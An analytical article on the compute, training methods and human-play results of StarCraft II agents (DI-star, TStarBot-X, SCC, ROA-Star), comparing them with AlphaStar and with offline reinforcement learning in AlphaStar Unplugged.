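DI-star used far less hardware in total than AlphaStar. But AlphaStar learned to play all three races against one another, and it used only slightly more hardware per race than DI-star used for its single match-up.

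### Imitating human games

The developers describe the training in their GitHub guide, *guidance to small scale training*. They first trained the network to imitate 160,000 replays from players rated above 4,000. This took 165,000 updates of about one second each, or roughly two days, on 56 Nvidia A100 GPUs. They also used 1,792 CPU cores to extract the trajectories, which is slow because decoding each replay requires running StarCraft II. They then fine-tuned the network on 7,000 replays from players rated above 5,800.

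Each update used 336 sequences of 64 steps, so the two days of training covered

336 × 64 × 165,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁹ steps,

or about 22,000 steps per replay. The two players in a ten-minute game probably take a few thousand actions between them, so the network must have gone through most games several times.

The agent won 87 of 100 games against the Elite bot before fine-tuning and 97 of 100 afterwards. AlphaStar's imitation agents scored almost the same, 87% and 96%, in Protoss-against-Protoss games. DI-star used a sixth as many replays as AlphaStar's 971,000, but comparing the totals is misleading because AlphaStar's replays covered every match-up. If players chose the three races equally often, only about 108,000 of them were Zerg against Zerg.

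The guide doesn't state how many of DI-star's 160,000 replays were Zerg against Zerg. *TacticCraft* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which adds adjustable tactics to DI-star, used about 50,000 Zerg-against-Zerg replays that the DI-star team supplied. If those were the only such games among the 160,000, DI-star had about half as many as AlphaStar, and if all 160,000 were Zerg against Zerg, it had more. Either way, the result isn't good evidence that imitation works with a sixth of the data.

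The Elite bot is also a weak opponent. DeepMind rated it about as strong as a human player in the Gold league, the third-lowest of seven leagues. DI-star's developers rate their imitation agent at Diamond, two leagues below Grandmaster.

### Adapting the network to Zerg

The developers found that predicting human actions more accurately didn't always make a network play better, so they chose many design details by testing imitation agents against the game's scripted bots. They also had to deal with Zerg having been AlphaStar's weakest race, and with the tendency of Zerg-against-Zerg training to produce short games full of simple rushes.

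Some changes give the network better information. AlphaStar rescales every map to 128 by 128 squares, while DI-star keeps the map's original size so that it can place buildings more precisely. DI-star's network also receives a list of the orders its units are carrying out. According to the developers, this greatly reduced the number of duplicate buildings. Without the list, an agent may send a second worker to construct the same building because it doesn't detect that the first order is under way.

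AlphaStar can select at most 64 units for one order, but a Zerg player may have more than a hundred. DI-star also picks units one at a time, but at the last pick it adds every remaining unit whose probability is higher than that of ending the selection. This lets it command a whole army without changing how the network trains.

The developers removed some of the hand-written rules that Liu had criticized in AlphaStar, including the list of actions available at each moment, and report that this had no effect on performance. At least some of AlphaStar's hand-coded knowledge was therefore unnecessary, and a team applying the method to a new task might be able to skip writing such rules.

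They also changed the strategy statistic z:

- The build order includes at most eight orders for Zerglings. Zerg players make so many of these cheap units that they would otherwise crowd more informative entries out of the list.
- The summary leaves out most defensive buildings. A human usually builds them in response to a particular attack, so an agent that copied them would build them whether or not it was under attack.
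- During a match, the program sets z to zero once the game has lasted longer than the human game it came from.

The last change helps after a failed rush. Suppose z comes from a game that a human won in five minutes with Zerglings. If DI-star's opponent survives the same attack, z contains no plan for what to do next, and an agent still following it would probably keep making Zerglings. Setting z to zero lets the agent choose a different strategy.

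### How much self-play DI-star needed

For the self-play stage, the developers used 128 A100 GPUs and about 10,000 CPU cores. They divided the GPUs among four learners, each of which trained one agent. The CPU cores ran 300 actors.

By default, DI-star's actors also run the network on CPUs. In a test with 16 simultaneous games, choosing actions took 0.25 seconds on a CPU and 0.16 seconds on a GPU. The GPU was only slightly faster because it had to wait for observations from several games before processing them together.

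The developers and the company give different training times. The guide on GitHub gives two months for 2.2 million updates, while SenseTime (2022) gives five weeks in its public announcement of DI-star. The guide also gives a time of about 1.5 seconds per update, from which the total follows:

2,200,000 × 1.5 seconds = 3.3 million seconds ≈ 38 days.

That is about five and a half weeks, so SenseTime's figure is close to the time the learners were running. The two months may include interruptions, or the developers may have rounded up.

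Each update used 192 sequences of 64 steps, which gives the speed of each learner:

192 × 64 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 8,200 steps per second.

AlphaStar's learners processed about 50,000 steps per second, six times as many as DI-star's. Over the whole run, each DI-star learner processed about 2.7 × 10¹⁰ steps, a seventh as many as an AlphaStar learner.

SenseTime also reports that DI-star played 100 million games. The four learners together processed about 1.1 × 10¹¹ steps, or 1,100 per game. If DI-star, like AlphaStar, waited an average of 0.37 seconds between observations, the average game lasted just under seven minutes. That is plausible for Zerg against Zerg, so the company's figure is consistent with those from the developers. If the learners also used each step only once, DI-star's agents played the equivalent of about 1,300 years, roughly a tenth as much as AlphaStar's league.

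The hardware differs much less once AlphaStar's is divided among its three races:

| | AlphaStar, per race | DI-star |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in training | 4 | 4 |
| Match-ups to learn | 3 | 1 |
| Machine-learning chips | 128 TPU v3 devices | 128 A100 GPUs |
| CPU cores | 16,800 | About 10,000 |
| Training time | 44 days | About 38 days |
| Speed of each learner | 50,000 steps per second | 8,200 steps per second |

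The comparison is rough because the two kinds of chip aren't equivalent, but DI-star evidently used less compute mainly by attempting a smaller task. A team that wanted agents for all three races would have to repeat the run for each race and also train the agents for the other match-ups. The total compute could easily approach AlphaStar's.

DI-star also used its learning hardware less efficiently, processing about 260 steps per second on each GPU, compared with about 3,100 on each of AlphaStar's TPU devices. Memory may be part of the reason, since each GPU could hold only six sequences at a time. The full-size maps also add work, and DeepMind may have had faster software. A group that copies the published method can't count on matching AlphaStar's efficiency.

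The self-play run took about 117,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $117,000 at $1 per GPU-hour. The imitation stage took about 2,600 GPU-hours before fine-tuning. As with AlphaStar, nearly all the computing went into self-play.

### Changes to self-play and the league

DI-star's developers made several changes to save computing power or to compensate for having less of it. First, they gave the value network only selected information about the opponent, because giving it all of the opponent's observations, as AlphaStar does, doubles the amount of data that the actors have to send. The change saved enough memory for each GPU to process six sequences at once instead of four.

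Before self-play, the developers train only the value network. The policy already plays reasonably well because it has learned from human games, but the value network hasn't yet learned to predict results. If both started learning together, the value network's bad predictions could undo some of what the policy had learned by imitation.

AlphaStar had two league exploiters for each race. DI-star keeps one and replaces the other with an "expert exploiter", which uses only one group of hand-picked strategies at a time, such as those based on Mutalisks or Hydralisks. The guide doesn't explain the change, but it probably helps with the problem of short games. If every agent in the league rushes, none of them learns to face units that take longer to produce. An exploiter that has to build Mutalisks gives the main agent regular practice against them.

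Hand-picking strategies adds human knowledge of the game to the league, but it gives the main agent no extra practice against strategies the developers didn't think of. DeepMind's 17 test opponents tested how well an agent copes with unfamiliar play. The hand-picked strategies can't do this because the main agent has already trained against them.

The developers also changed how exploiters restart. Early in training, exploiters return to the imitation policy, as in AlphaStar's league, but later they restart from a saved version of the main agent. The developers write that by then it would be nearly impossible for an exploiter to catch up from the imitation policy. They credit this idea to Tencent's TStarBot-X, whose designers had met the same problem. But an exploiter that starts as a copy of the main agent is more likely to share the weaknesses it is supposed to find.

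Halfway through training, the developers reduced the number of maps from seven to three, which gave the agent more practice on each. Because maps differ in the distances between bases and the places to build, the agent may play worse on the other four, and worse still on maps it has never seen.

### Training on a single computer

The guide also includes a version of the training for a single PC, which needs 32 GB of memory and a graphics card with 8 GB, such as Nvidia's RTX 3070. The user downloads 9,000 Zerg-against-Zerg replays (276 MB), trains a network to imitate them, and then improves it by self-play on a single map.

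By default, each imitation update uses 64 steps (two sequences of 32), compared with 21,504 in the large run. At one update per second, the PC would need almost two years to process as many steps as the large run did in two days. The guide advises anyone with more memory to use larger updates because they make learning much more efficient. Updates with so few steps also make training less stable. The developers warn that the network can get stuck early on, so they start with small changes to the weights and increase them gradually.

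The developers test the resulting agent against the game's scripted opponent at level 3 of 10, because they don't expect it to compete at higher levels. They don't report how often it wins. A student can use the recipe to run every stage of the method and experiment with the code, but nothing in the guide suggests that the resulting agent is nearly as strong as the downloadable ones.

### How good the finished agent is

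The documentation copied on Ecosyste.ms describes the main self-play agent's skill as equal to "master or grandmaster". These are the two highest leagues, and their players range from strong amateurs to world champions. The developers don't explain how they arrived at this description. They also haven't published a match-making rating, although DeepMind published one for each of AlphaStar's final agents.

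SenseTime made a stronger claim in its June 2022 announcement, writing that DI-star had reached "parity with top professional players in multiple games", but it named no opponents and gave no scores. Its main evidence was a statement by Zhou Hang, an eight-time StarCraft II champion of China, that DI-star's performance was comparable to that of professionals. Zhou is well qualified to judge, but he was also head of research and development in the SenseTime division responsible for game AI. On the website of its computing platform, SenseTime repeats the claim of Grandmaster level but concedes that AI doesn't yet understand the game better than people do and that its results vary greatly from race to race.

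The developers name only one opponent, Harstem, a Dutch professional who normally plays Protoss. The project's documentation links to a video of the games but doesn't give the result. If the agent was one of the public ones, which play only Zerg against Zerg, Harstem had to play an unfamiliar race, as Wünsch did against AlphaStar in December 2018. Even a clear win for DI-star would then be weak evidence of how it would do against a professional Zerg player.

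The conditions of DI-star's games are also unclear. The guide on GitHub mentions neither a limit on actions per minute nor a camera, both of which restricted the 2019 version of AlphaStar. The network's input no longer includes information about which units are on the screen, which suggests that DI-star doesn't have to move a camera. If so, a "grandmaster" result would mean less for DI-star than it did for AlphaStar.

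Ma and colleagues provide some evidence from outside SenseTime. They kept DI-star's network unchanged and added small networks, called adapters, that shift its choices toward a tactic such as an early attack or a quick third base. Early in training, when the adapters had changed DI-star's play only slightly, the adapted agents won 81% to 89% of their games against the level 10 scripted AI. After longer training, they won only 14% to 18%, so adapting DI-star to particular tactics eventually greatly weakened its general play.

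The early results confirm that the public agent is competent, but not that it is near professional level. TStarBot1 did about as well against the same bot and still lost most of its games against Platinum and Diamond players. DI-star is probably much stronger than TStarBot1, since its developers estimate that the imitation stage alone brought it to about Diamond level, and weeks of self-play followed. It is uncertain how far above Diamond it got.

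Outsiders could measure DI-star's strength, because anyone with a suitable PC can download the agent and play against it as often as they like. Thirty games against rated players, as many as DeepMind used for each of its final agents, would place DI-star's rating within about 250 points. The players would have to use version 4.10.0 of the game, the version the developers use for their tests, and most of them would need to be Zerg specialists for the result to mean much.

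## How far have other groups cut the cost of self-play?

Before SenseTime released DI-star, Tencent and the Beijing company inspir.ai had each trained a StarCraft II agent with AlphaStar's method and far less computing power. Tencent followed in 2023 with a second agent, ROA-Star. Like DI-star, all three learned a single match-up, which removes much of the computation. The rest of the reduction came from changes to the method, and these changes help show which parts of AlphaStar's computation were necessary.

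### A smaller copy of AlphaStar's league

TStarBot-X, the earlier Tencent agent, plays Zerg against Zerg on one map. Its team had 144 Nvidia V100 GPUs and 13,440 CPU cores. To save computing power, the team used a network with 20 million weights, a seventh as many as AlphaStar's.

The agent began by imitating 309,571 human replays, but at first it beat the Elite bot in only 68% of games. Much of what players do is routine, so Han and colleagues changed the training to sample waits and the game's all-purpose "Smart" command less often, and rare actions up to ten times more often. The win rate rose to 85%, and fine-tuning on 1,500 replays of stronger players brought it to 90%. The imitation agent still sometimes lost to people in the Platinum league, one level below the Diamond rank that Han and colleagues credit to AlphaStar's imitation agents.

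The team then trained its own league of one main agent and four exploiters, modeled on AlphaStar's. Tencent's learners processed steps at 1/30 of the speed of AlphaStar's whole league, and its actors produced new steps at 1/73 of the speed. The gap in new steps is wider because TStarBot-X trained on each step five times on average, compared with twice for AlphaStar. AlphaStar was training agents for three races, so per race Tencent's league was about 10 times slower at learning and 24 times slower at generating new steps.

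The copied league kept getting stronger but hardly varied its play. In several attempts, the main agent settled within a few days on one of two early attacks, a Zergling rush or a Roach push. The exploiters were meant to force it to adapt, but they also used few other units.

Han and colleagues blame the exploiters' lack of training time. AlphaStar's main exploiters could train for up to four billion steps before restarting from the imitation policy. On Tencent's hardware, that many steps would have taken more than ten days, so the league would have gained very few new opponents. With shorter training periods, the exploiters restarted before they could challenge the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved.

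Speed may not be the whole explanation, since TStarBot-X also had a smaller network and a weaker imitation agent. The match-up probably contributed too. AlphaStar had a much larger league, but its style in this match-up was also narrow. Han and colleagues found that it built only Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens in its Zerg-against-Zerg games against people.

### How Tencent repaired the league

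Tencent made three changes. The first gave the exploiters **different human strategies to start from**. The team made six copies of the imitation network and fine-tuned each on replays featuring one unit or tactic, such as Mutalisks, burrowing Lurkers or an attack with workers. An exploiter that starts from the Mutalisk copy doesn't have to discover Mutalisks by chance.

The exploiters could also build on their earlier training. At each restart, the program looked for a recent exploiter that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent. If it found one, training resumed from there. Otherwise, the exploiter returned to its imitation network. This let a promising attack develop over several periods of about 12 hours, while the program dropped attacks that no longer worked.

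**Rule-based guidance** taught the main agent some facts that a human could read in a manual. The team wrote six rules for particular situations, such as building a Hydralisk Den or a Spire, which unlock units that can fight aircraft, after seeing an enemy air unit. In those situations, the training program adds the penalty

KL(π_rule(·|s) ‖ π(·|s))

where π_rule can put all its probability on the recommended action a. The penalty is then −log π(a|s), as in imitation. Everywhere else the penalty is zero. The agent can still learn to ignore a rule if following it loses enough games.

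The last repair **limited changes to the policy**. During the first four minutes of each game, training penalized the main agent for departing from the version saved about 12 hours earlier. AlphaStar's similar penalty always refers to the original imitation policy. Han and colleagues argue that their imitation agent was so weak that staying close to it would have held the main agent back. A recent version is a better reference because it improves along with the agent. However, their published formula also keeps the penalty for departing from human play, so they loosened the agent's tie to it less than their argument suggests.

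The team compared these changes by running four leagues for a week each on the full hardware. The different starting strategies made the main agent clearly stronger than the one in the copied league. Adding the rules improved it only slightly more, probably because they covered so few situations, but adding the limit on policy changes improved it a lot. In the main 57-day run, the team switched on this limit only after day 42, and the agents' ratings then rose much faster.

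The finished TStarBot-X agent and its late versions won 35 of 36 games against four people. Two Master players lost all 24 of their games, but neither specialized in Zerg. The results against the two Grandmaster players mean more because both played Zerg regularly. One lost all seven games and the other lost four of five. TStarBot-X didn't have to move a camera, but it averaged 232 actions per minute, fewer than AlphaStar's Zerg agent. The player who won a game said the agent was poor at multitasking.

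Over the 57 days, the league generated about 2 × 10¹⁰ new steps, roughly a twentieth of the estimated total for each of AlphaStar's races. Training a Grandmaster-level opponent for one match-up evidently took less experience than AlphaStar used, but Tencent replaced some of that experience with hand-picked strategies and hand-written rules.

### SCC: fewer replays and a smaller network

inspir.ai cut the amount of play much further with StarCraft Commander, or SCC, which it trained for Terran against Terran on one map. Wang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *SCC*, also tested how many human games an agent needs, a question that AlphaStar's experiments had left open.

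They trained imitation agents on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 replays. At their best, all three won slightly more than 70% of games against the Elite bot. Using replays from stronger players helped more than adding replays. With 17,173 replays from players rated above 5,300, the win rate reached about 85%, roughly ten points higher than with a similar number of replays from players rated above 4,300.

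The full set of replays became more useful when each update of the network used more examples. The final imitation agent learned from all 105,034 replays in large batches, then from 3,458 wins by players rated above 5,500. It beat the Elite bot in 97% of games. A few thousand replays can produce a competent imitator, but performance with the smallest set soon fell after its peak, a sign that the network was memorizing particular games. The team didn't try self-play from an agent trained on so few replays, and such an agent might know too few strategies to train a varied league.

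The team saved memory by giving the network a map of 64 by 64 squares instead of 128 by 128. This nearly halved the size of each training example and hardly affected how well the network learned by imitation. The network had 49 million weights, about a third as many as AlphaStar's.

In SCC's self-play, as in Tencent's, exploiters that started from the imitation agent took longer and longer to become useful. SCC addressed this with "agent branching", in which a new exploiter starts as a copy of the current main agent and receives a reward for following a chosen z, the summary of a human strategy, as well as for winning. Exploiters rewarded only for winning seldom learned to carry out the Reaper rush, an early Terran attack that people often use, well. Exploiters trained with branching did, and the main agent learned to defend against it.

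Each SCC agent played about 1,000 games at a time, and its learner processed 800 steps per second, compared with 50,000 for AlphaStar. The longest-trained agent trained for 58 days. Wang and colleagues estimated that each agent gained 30 years of playing experience, less than 3% of the estimate for each 2019 AlphaStar agent. They didn't publish the number of GPUs, so the saving in money is unknown.

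During training, successive versions of SCC won 17 of 20 games against four human players ranked from Diamond to Grandmaster. In June 2020, the final agents beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each at a live event. All the games were Terran against Terran on the training map.

Huang and colleagues, who built ROA-Star, object that SCC had no limit on its actions per minute (APM). Only a processing delay of about 100 milliseconds and the waiting times it chose slowed it down. Its average rose from 250 to about 400 APM during training, with peaks just under 1,000. Wang and colleagues consider this comparable to top players, but human averages include redundant clicks, and AlphaStar's final Terran agent averaged 200. The increase during training also suggests that acting faster helped SCC win.

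TIME and TooDming were more impressed by SCC's economy, steady expansion and constant harassment than by its unit control, which they thought could improve. But harassing an opponent in several places while expanding also takes many actions. SCC is therefore good evidence that an agent can learn strong play from little experience, but weaker evidence that it can beat professionals at a human pace.

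### ROA-Star: telling the exploiters what to try

ROA-Star plays Protoss against Protoss on one map and starts from 120,938 replays. Before training it, Huang and colleagues examined why AlphaStar's exploiters became less successful late in training. They rebuilt the league on their own hardware and saw the same decline within ten days. The main agent had become too strong for exploiters to find its weaknesses by searching freely, so they gave most exploiters a particular strategy.

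In half of all restarts, the exploiter returns to the imitation policy and must learn a strategy that the main agent can't yet follow accurately, which exposes the main agent to unfamiliar plans. In another 30%, the exploiter starts as a copy of the main agent and practises one of the strategies with which that agent wins most often. It keeps that strategy until its next restart so that it can concentrate on controlling its units well. In the remaining 20%, the exploiter receives no strategy, as in AlphaStar.

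AlphaStar's reward for following a build order depended on how many items differed from the human's list, so an exploiter could collect most of the reward by building the common items and skipping the one that mattered. For example, a plan to attack with invisible Dark Templar fails without the building that unlocks them. ROA-Star rewards items only up to the first mistake. Its training program also directly raises the probability of the action that would have produced the missing item.

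Huang and colleagues tested this on six rarely used build orders. After 400 million steps, the exploiters built the last item correctly in 50% to 80% of the games in which they had completed everything before it. With AlphaStar's reward, the figure was zero for all six.

The other major change deals with AlphaStar's poor scouting. The team used human replays to train a separate network that predicts, from what the agent has seen, how many units of each type the opponent has, which upgrades are under way and where important buildings are. The policy receives this network's internal summary as an extra input.

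The predictions also provide a reward for scouting. During training, the program knows what the opponent is really doing, so it can calculate the prediction error

H(t) = −Σᵢ yᵢ log Pᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the others, and Pᵢ is the probability that the network gave it. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives a reward equal to the fall in this error. Suppose the network gives a 10% chance to a hidden building that the opponent has in fact constructed. If a scout finds evidence that raises the prediction to 80%, the error falls from 2.3 to 0.2 and the reward is 2.1. The agent pays no penalty when the error rises, because prediction becomes harder as the game goes on.

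In a five-day test, adding the predictions and the scouting reward to the rebuilt AlphaStar raised its win rate against an attack with Stalkers from 22% to 52%. Its win rate against three other strategies rose by six to ten percentage points. The agent also found new enemy buildings much sooner.

Huang and colleagues then compared the complete ROA-Star with the rebuilt AlphaStar after ten days of training on the same hardware. They tested both main agents against every player saved in either league:

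| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70% | 84% |
| Win rate against the most difficult opponent | 1% | 44% |

The rebuilt agent looked fairly strong on average, but one of the saved players beat it almost every time. ROA-Star had no such weakness against these opponents. The 1% result shows how badly AlphaStar's method can fail with less training time and computing power. It doesn't describe DeepMind's own agent, which had more of both and trained against all three races.

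### ROA-Star against professionals

Tencent tested the final agent in repeated games against the same players, which AlphaStar's Battle.net matches had excluded. Three professional Protoss players, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world for that race, each played it 20 times, with a week's break after the first ten games. They could study the replays between games, and Huang and colleagues encouraged them to look for weaknesses. Two of the players chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss.

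ROA-Star drew 10–10 with both Jieshi and MacSed and beat Cyan 12–8. It led all three early on, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played. These results are still much stronger evidence that an agent is hard to exploit than those for SCC or the December 2018 AlphaStar, since neither had played 20 games against the same opponent. ROA-Star also won three of five games against herO, who was ranked second in the world among Protoss players.

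ROA-Star is more fairly described as professional level in one match-up than as superhuman, the term Huang and colleagues use. It won 32 of 60 games against players outside the top 15, which is not enough to call it superhuman in the sense used for chess and Go. The agent had to wait at least 130 milliseconds between actions, which allowed about 37 actions in five seconds, compared with 22 for the 2019 AlphaStar. In practice it averaged fewer than 240 actions per minute, so it was much slower than SCC.

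### Did ROA-Star use orders of magnitude less?

Huang and colleagues also write that they trained ROA-Star with "orders of magnitude less resources than AlphaStar". Their own figures don't bear this out:

| | AlphaStar | ROA-Star | AlphaStar ÷ ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU cores per agent | 4,100 | 4,600 | 0.9 |
| Simultaneous games per agent | 16,000 | 2,400 | 6.7 |
| Steps per second, each learner | 50,000 | 11,000 | 4.5 |
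| Total steps, each main agent | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 4.4 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 |
| Agents in training | 12 | 4 | 3 |

Each AlphaStar agent used 256 TPU cores and each ROA-Star agent used 64 V100 GPUs. A V100 has a top speed of about 125 trillion operations per second, compared with about 53 trillion for a TPU core, so the AlphaStar agent's TPU cores had only 1.7 times the combined top speed of the ROA-Star agent's GPUs. ROA-Star also trained for six days longer.

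AlphaStar's league trained for about 13 times as many steps as ROA-Star's, based on the steps per agent multiplied by the number of agents. A factor of three comes from ROA-Star training one race instead of three. ROA-Star used only modestly less computing power per agent. Its main advance was to produce a more robust agent with a similar amount of hardware.

TStarBot-X, SCC and ROA-Star all reduced how much their exploiters had to search, often by starting them with a particular human strategy instead of general human play. These versions of the method therefore depend even more on knowing which strategies people use.

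### Training on one computer

Researchers with a single machine have mostly had to simplify the game or accept a weak agent. Mini-AlphaStar, the reimplementation from Nanjing University, keeps nearly all of AlphaStar's structure at a smaller scale. Its memory network has one layer instead of three, it runs 512 games at once instead of 16,000, and its league trains four agents instead of twelve. Liu and colleagues confirmed that the code runs but described the final performance as "not ideal" and gave no win rates. They had also not yet finished the code that generates z.

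*Applying Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Methods to Create Neural-Network-Based Agents for Playing StarCraft II* (2021) trained an agent to play the full game on a consumer PC with one GPU. The agent did fairly well against the scripted bots on one map, but its developers consider it much weaker than the large agents.

Simplifying the agent's decisions has worked better. *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft II* (2022) extends the Nanjing group's earlier agent, which chose among macro-actions extracted from expert games. The new version arranges several networks in a hierarchy and trains against scripted opponents of increasing difficulty. Huang and colleagues credit it with beating the built-in AI using very little computing power. It needs so little because its task is easier. Macro-actions reduce the number of choices, and scripted opponents don't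 adapt.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft Micromanagement with Influence Maps and Cluster-Based Scripts*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) leave out the economy and train an agent only for battles. They store what it learns in tables instead of a neural network. They still consider the computing cost of agents like AlphaStar an unsolved problem, despite TStarBot-X.

In October 2026 a Reddit user called ToraxXx presented an agent for Warcraft III, another Blizzard strategy game, that had trained entirely on one desktop computer. Voss (2026) reports in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop* that the agent won 90% of games against the built-in "insane" opponent, which sees the whole map and collects double income. The agent used no human games or scripted strategy. During training, the program kept adjusting the built-in opponent's income so that the agent won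 about half its games. This solves the problem that random play almost never wins, because even a beginner can beat an opponent with little enough income.

The result is impressive for one person, but Voss doesn't report the computer's specifications, the training time, or any games against people. Beating a cheating bot is weak evidence of general strength, as TStarBot1's losses to human players showed.

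### Self-play without human games

Pluto, an agent for Brood War, the expansion to the original 1998 StarCraft, appeared in July 2026. Its maker's page describes a single network that learned all three races by self-play, with no scripted play. The page doesn't mention human replays. If Pluto is strong, it challenges the view that a program must imitate people before it can learn StarCraft.

The published information doesn't yet show whether Pluto cut the cost of self-play, because its maker has released a test version but not the training hardware, the training time or any results. Running Pluto takes only an Nvidia GPU from the GTX 10 series or later and about 2.5 GB of its memory, but this is little evidence of what it cost to train. Pluto picks its opening from a list of named build orders according to its record against each opponent, so its maker may have supplied some human knowledge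 of openings.

Generals.io, a much simpler game, offers better evidence. Players expand across a grid, gather armies and try to capture the opponent's general under a fog of war, with only one type of unit and no technology to research. *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* describes two versions of an agent. The original imitated 16,320 human games and then trained by self-play. Self-play led it into a single aggressive style, much like the copied league of TStarBot-X. It became more versatile with extra rewards for territory, armies and castles, and a pool of three earlier versions of itself as opponents.

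The new version, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka and Schmid, 2026), drops the human games, the extra rewards and the pool of opponents, and uses an ordinary update rule on a modest budget. Its agent took first place on a leaderboard of more than 5,000 players and won 199 of 269 games against the two best humans.

It trained for 260 billion steps, nearly three times the estimated number of new steps for each AlphaStar agent. The developers could run that many because they had made their simulator 10,000 times faster. Something similar may be possible in other small games with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to a superhuman level in that board game for a few thousand dollars.

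StarCraft II has no comparably fast simulator yet, so agents have to train in Blizzard's own program, which runs much more slowly. A faster simulator would make each game cheaper to run, but the agent would still have to discover advanced units by choosing among 10²⁶ possible actions. Generals.io offers only hundreds of legal moves at a time, so success there doesn't show that StarCraft II agents can learn without human games.

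### The league-trained agents compared

The table compares AlphaStar with the four later StarCraft II agents that trained in a league. All of them used more than 100,000 replays and took five to nine weeks. TStarBot-X used about 197,000 GPU-hours and ROA-Star about 307,000, compared with 117,000 for DI-star's self-play on newer, faster GPUs. The results against people aren't directly comparable, because the agents played different races under different limits on speed and vision.

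| Agent | Human replays | Self-play hardware | Days | Races and maps | Results against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 971,000 | 384 TPU v3 devices, 50,400 CPU cores | 44 | All three races, four maps | Grandmaster; won 61 of 90 online games |
| TStarBot-X | 309,571 | 144 V100 GPUs, 13,440 CPU cores | 57 | Zerg against Zerg, one map | Won 35 of 36 against Master and Grandmaster players |
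| SCC | 105,034 | Not published | 58 | Terran against Terran, one map | Won 4 of 4 against two professionals, with no APM limit |
| DI-star | 160,000 | 128 A100 GPUs, about 10,000 CPU cores | About 38 | Zerg against Zerg, seven maps, later three | No published scores |
| ROA-Star | 120,938 | 256 V100 GPUs, 18,400 CPU cores | 50 | Protoss against Protoss, one map | Won 35 of 65 against four professionals |

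## Can recorded games replace self-play?

ROA-Star and the other league-trained agents started from human replays, but self-play took up nearly all of their training. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded games and their results, and plays no new games during training. DeepMind tried this in 2023 with 1.4 million human games. Its best agents won at least 95% of their games against a strong scripted bot but remained far weaker than AlphaStar's final agents.

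### What the agent cannot find out

Plain imitation doesn't take into account who won, so the agent copies the loser's blunders as readily as the winner's best moves. Offline reinforcement learning uses the results of the games to work out which human actions are worth repeating. To play better than the people in the data, the agent has to act differently from them, and the data are then less informative about what will happen. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), describes predicting the results of those different actions as answering "what if" questions.

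Suppose thousands of replays reach similar positions, and in four of them the player attacks with every worker. Such attacks normally succeed 30% of the time, but three of these four happen to win. In the data, the attack then has a 75% win rate, so an agent that looks for the best action will choose it. Other rare actions look worse than they are, but the agent doesn't choose those, so it tends to pick actions whose value is overestimated. In self-play it would try the attack, lose most of the games and correct its estimate, but an agent trained only on replays gets no such correction. With about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, nearly all are missing from the data, and the network can only estimate their value from similar actions.

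Levine and colleagues also give a formula for how fast an imitator's small errors can accumulate over a long game. If an agent imitates a perfect player and errs with probability ε in situations like those in the data, its number of mistakes over H decisions can grow in proportion to H²ε, because one error may lead to an unfamiliar situation from which the agent never recovers. If the agent could also learn the right action in the situations it reaches itself, the number would grow only in proportion to Hε. With 1,000 decisions and an error rate of 0.1%, it would make about one mistake instead of up to 1,000. This is a worst case, and the imitation agents described earlier did much better, but it explains why long games are especially difficult.

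### DeepMind's offline experiment

Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaStar Unplugged*, started from about 20 million games that Blizzard had made public. They kept games played on a narrow range of game versions by players rated above 3,500, which left 1.4 million games on ten maps. Each game supplies two trajectories, one for each player. The selected games add up to 30 years of play, compared with an estimated 13,000 years for AlphaStar's league.

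The rules allowed the developers to run an agent in the game to measure its strength, but not to train it on those games. One network had to play all three races, whereas AlphaStar had a separate network for each. The team measured each agent against seven fixed opponents: the "Very Hard" bot, the strongest that doesn't cheat, and six agents trained on the same data. Those six agents used the following methods:

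- **Imitation** worked much as in AlphaStar. The network received the human player's rating as an input, and in matches the developers set it to its highest value to get the best play the network had learned.
- **Fine-tuned imitation** continued training on wins by players rated above 6,200.
- **Offline actor-critic** trained a value network, the "critic", to predict the results of the human games, then used its predictions to improve the policy, the "actor". A second version, called emphatic, weighted the updates differently to keep training stable.
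- **MuZero Supervised** adapted MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and searches ahead in it. The team tested it with and without the search. With it, the agent samples about 20 likely actions, uses the model to predict where they lead, and favours those with better predicted results.

The actor-critic agents used the V-trace update described earlier, which needs the probability that the old policy gave to each action. That probability is unknown for human players, so the team used the imitation agent's estimate. The policy started as a copy of the imitation agent, so the ratio of new to old probability started at 1 for every action. The updates changed only how the agent chose the action type and the delay, and it continued to imitate humans when choosing units and targets.

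The table compares these agents with AlphaStar's, on an Elo scale that sets the Very Hard bot at 1,000.

| Agent | Elo rating | Win rate against Very Hard |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero Supervised with search | 1,578 | 95% |
| Emphatic offline actor-critic | 1,563 | 97% |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 | 98% |
| Fine-tuned imitation | 1,485 | 95% |
| MuZero Supervised without search | 1,425 | 92% |
| Imitation | 1,380 | 88% |
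| AlphaStar, imitation, one network for all races | 1,171 | 75% |
| AlphaStar, fine-tuned imitation, one network per race | 1,545 | 94% |
| AlphaStar, final agents | 2,968 | 100% |

Mathieu and colleagues emphasize that their three best agents won at least 90% of games against AlphaStar's all-race imitation agent. About half of that advantage came from better imitation, since their own imitation agent was already 209 Elo points stronger than AlphaStar's. The best offline method was 93 points ahead of fine-tuned imitation, enough to win about 63% of games against it. The order of the top three is uncertain because the differences are small.

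AlphaStar's fine-tuned imitation agents were almost as strong as the best offline agent, though each had to learn only one race. The imitation agents' average rating on Battle.net was 3,699. Mathieu and colleagues didn't test their offline agents against people, but this rating suggests that those agents would also beat most players and fall well short of Grandmaster.

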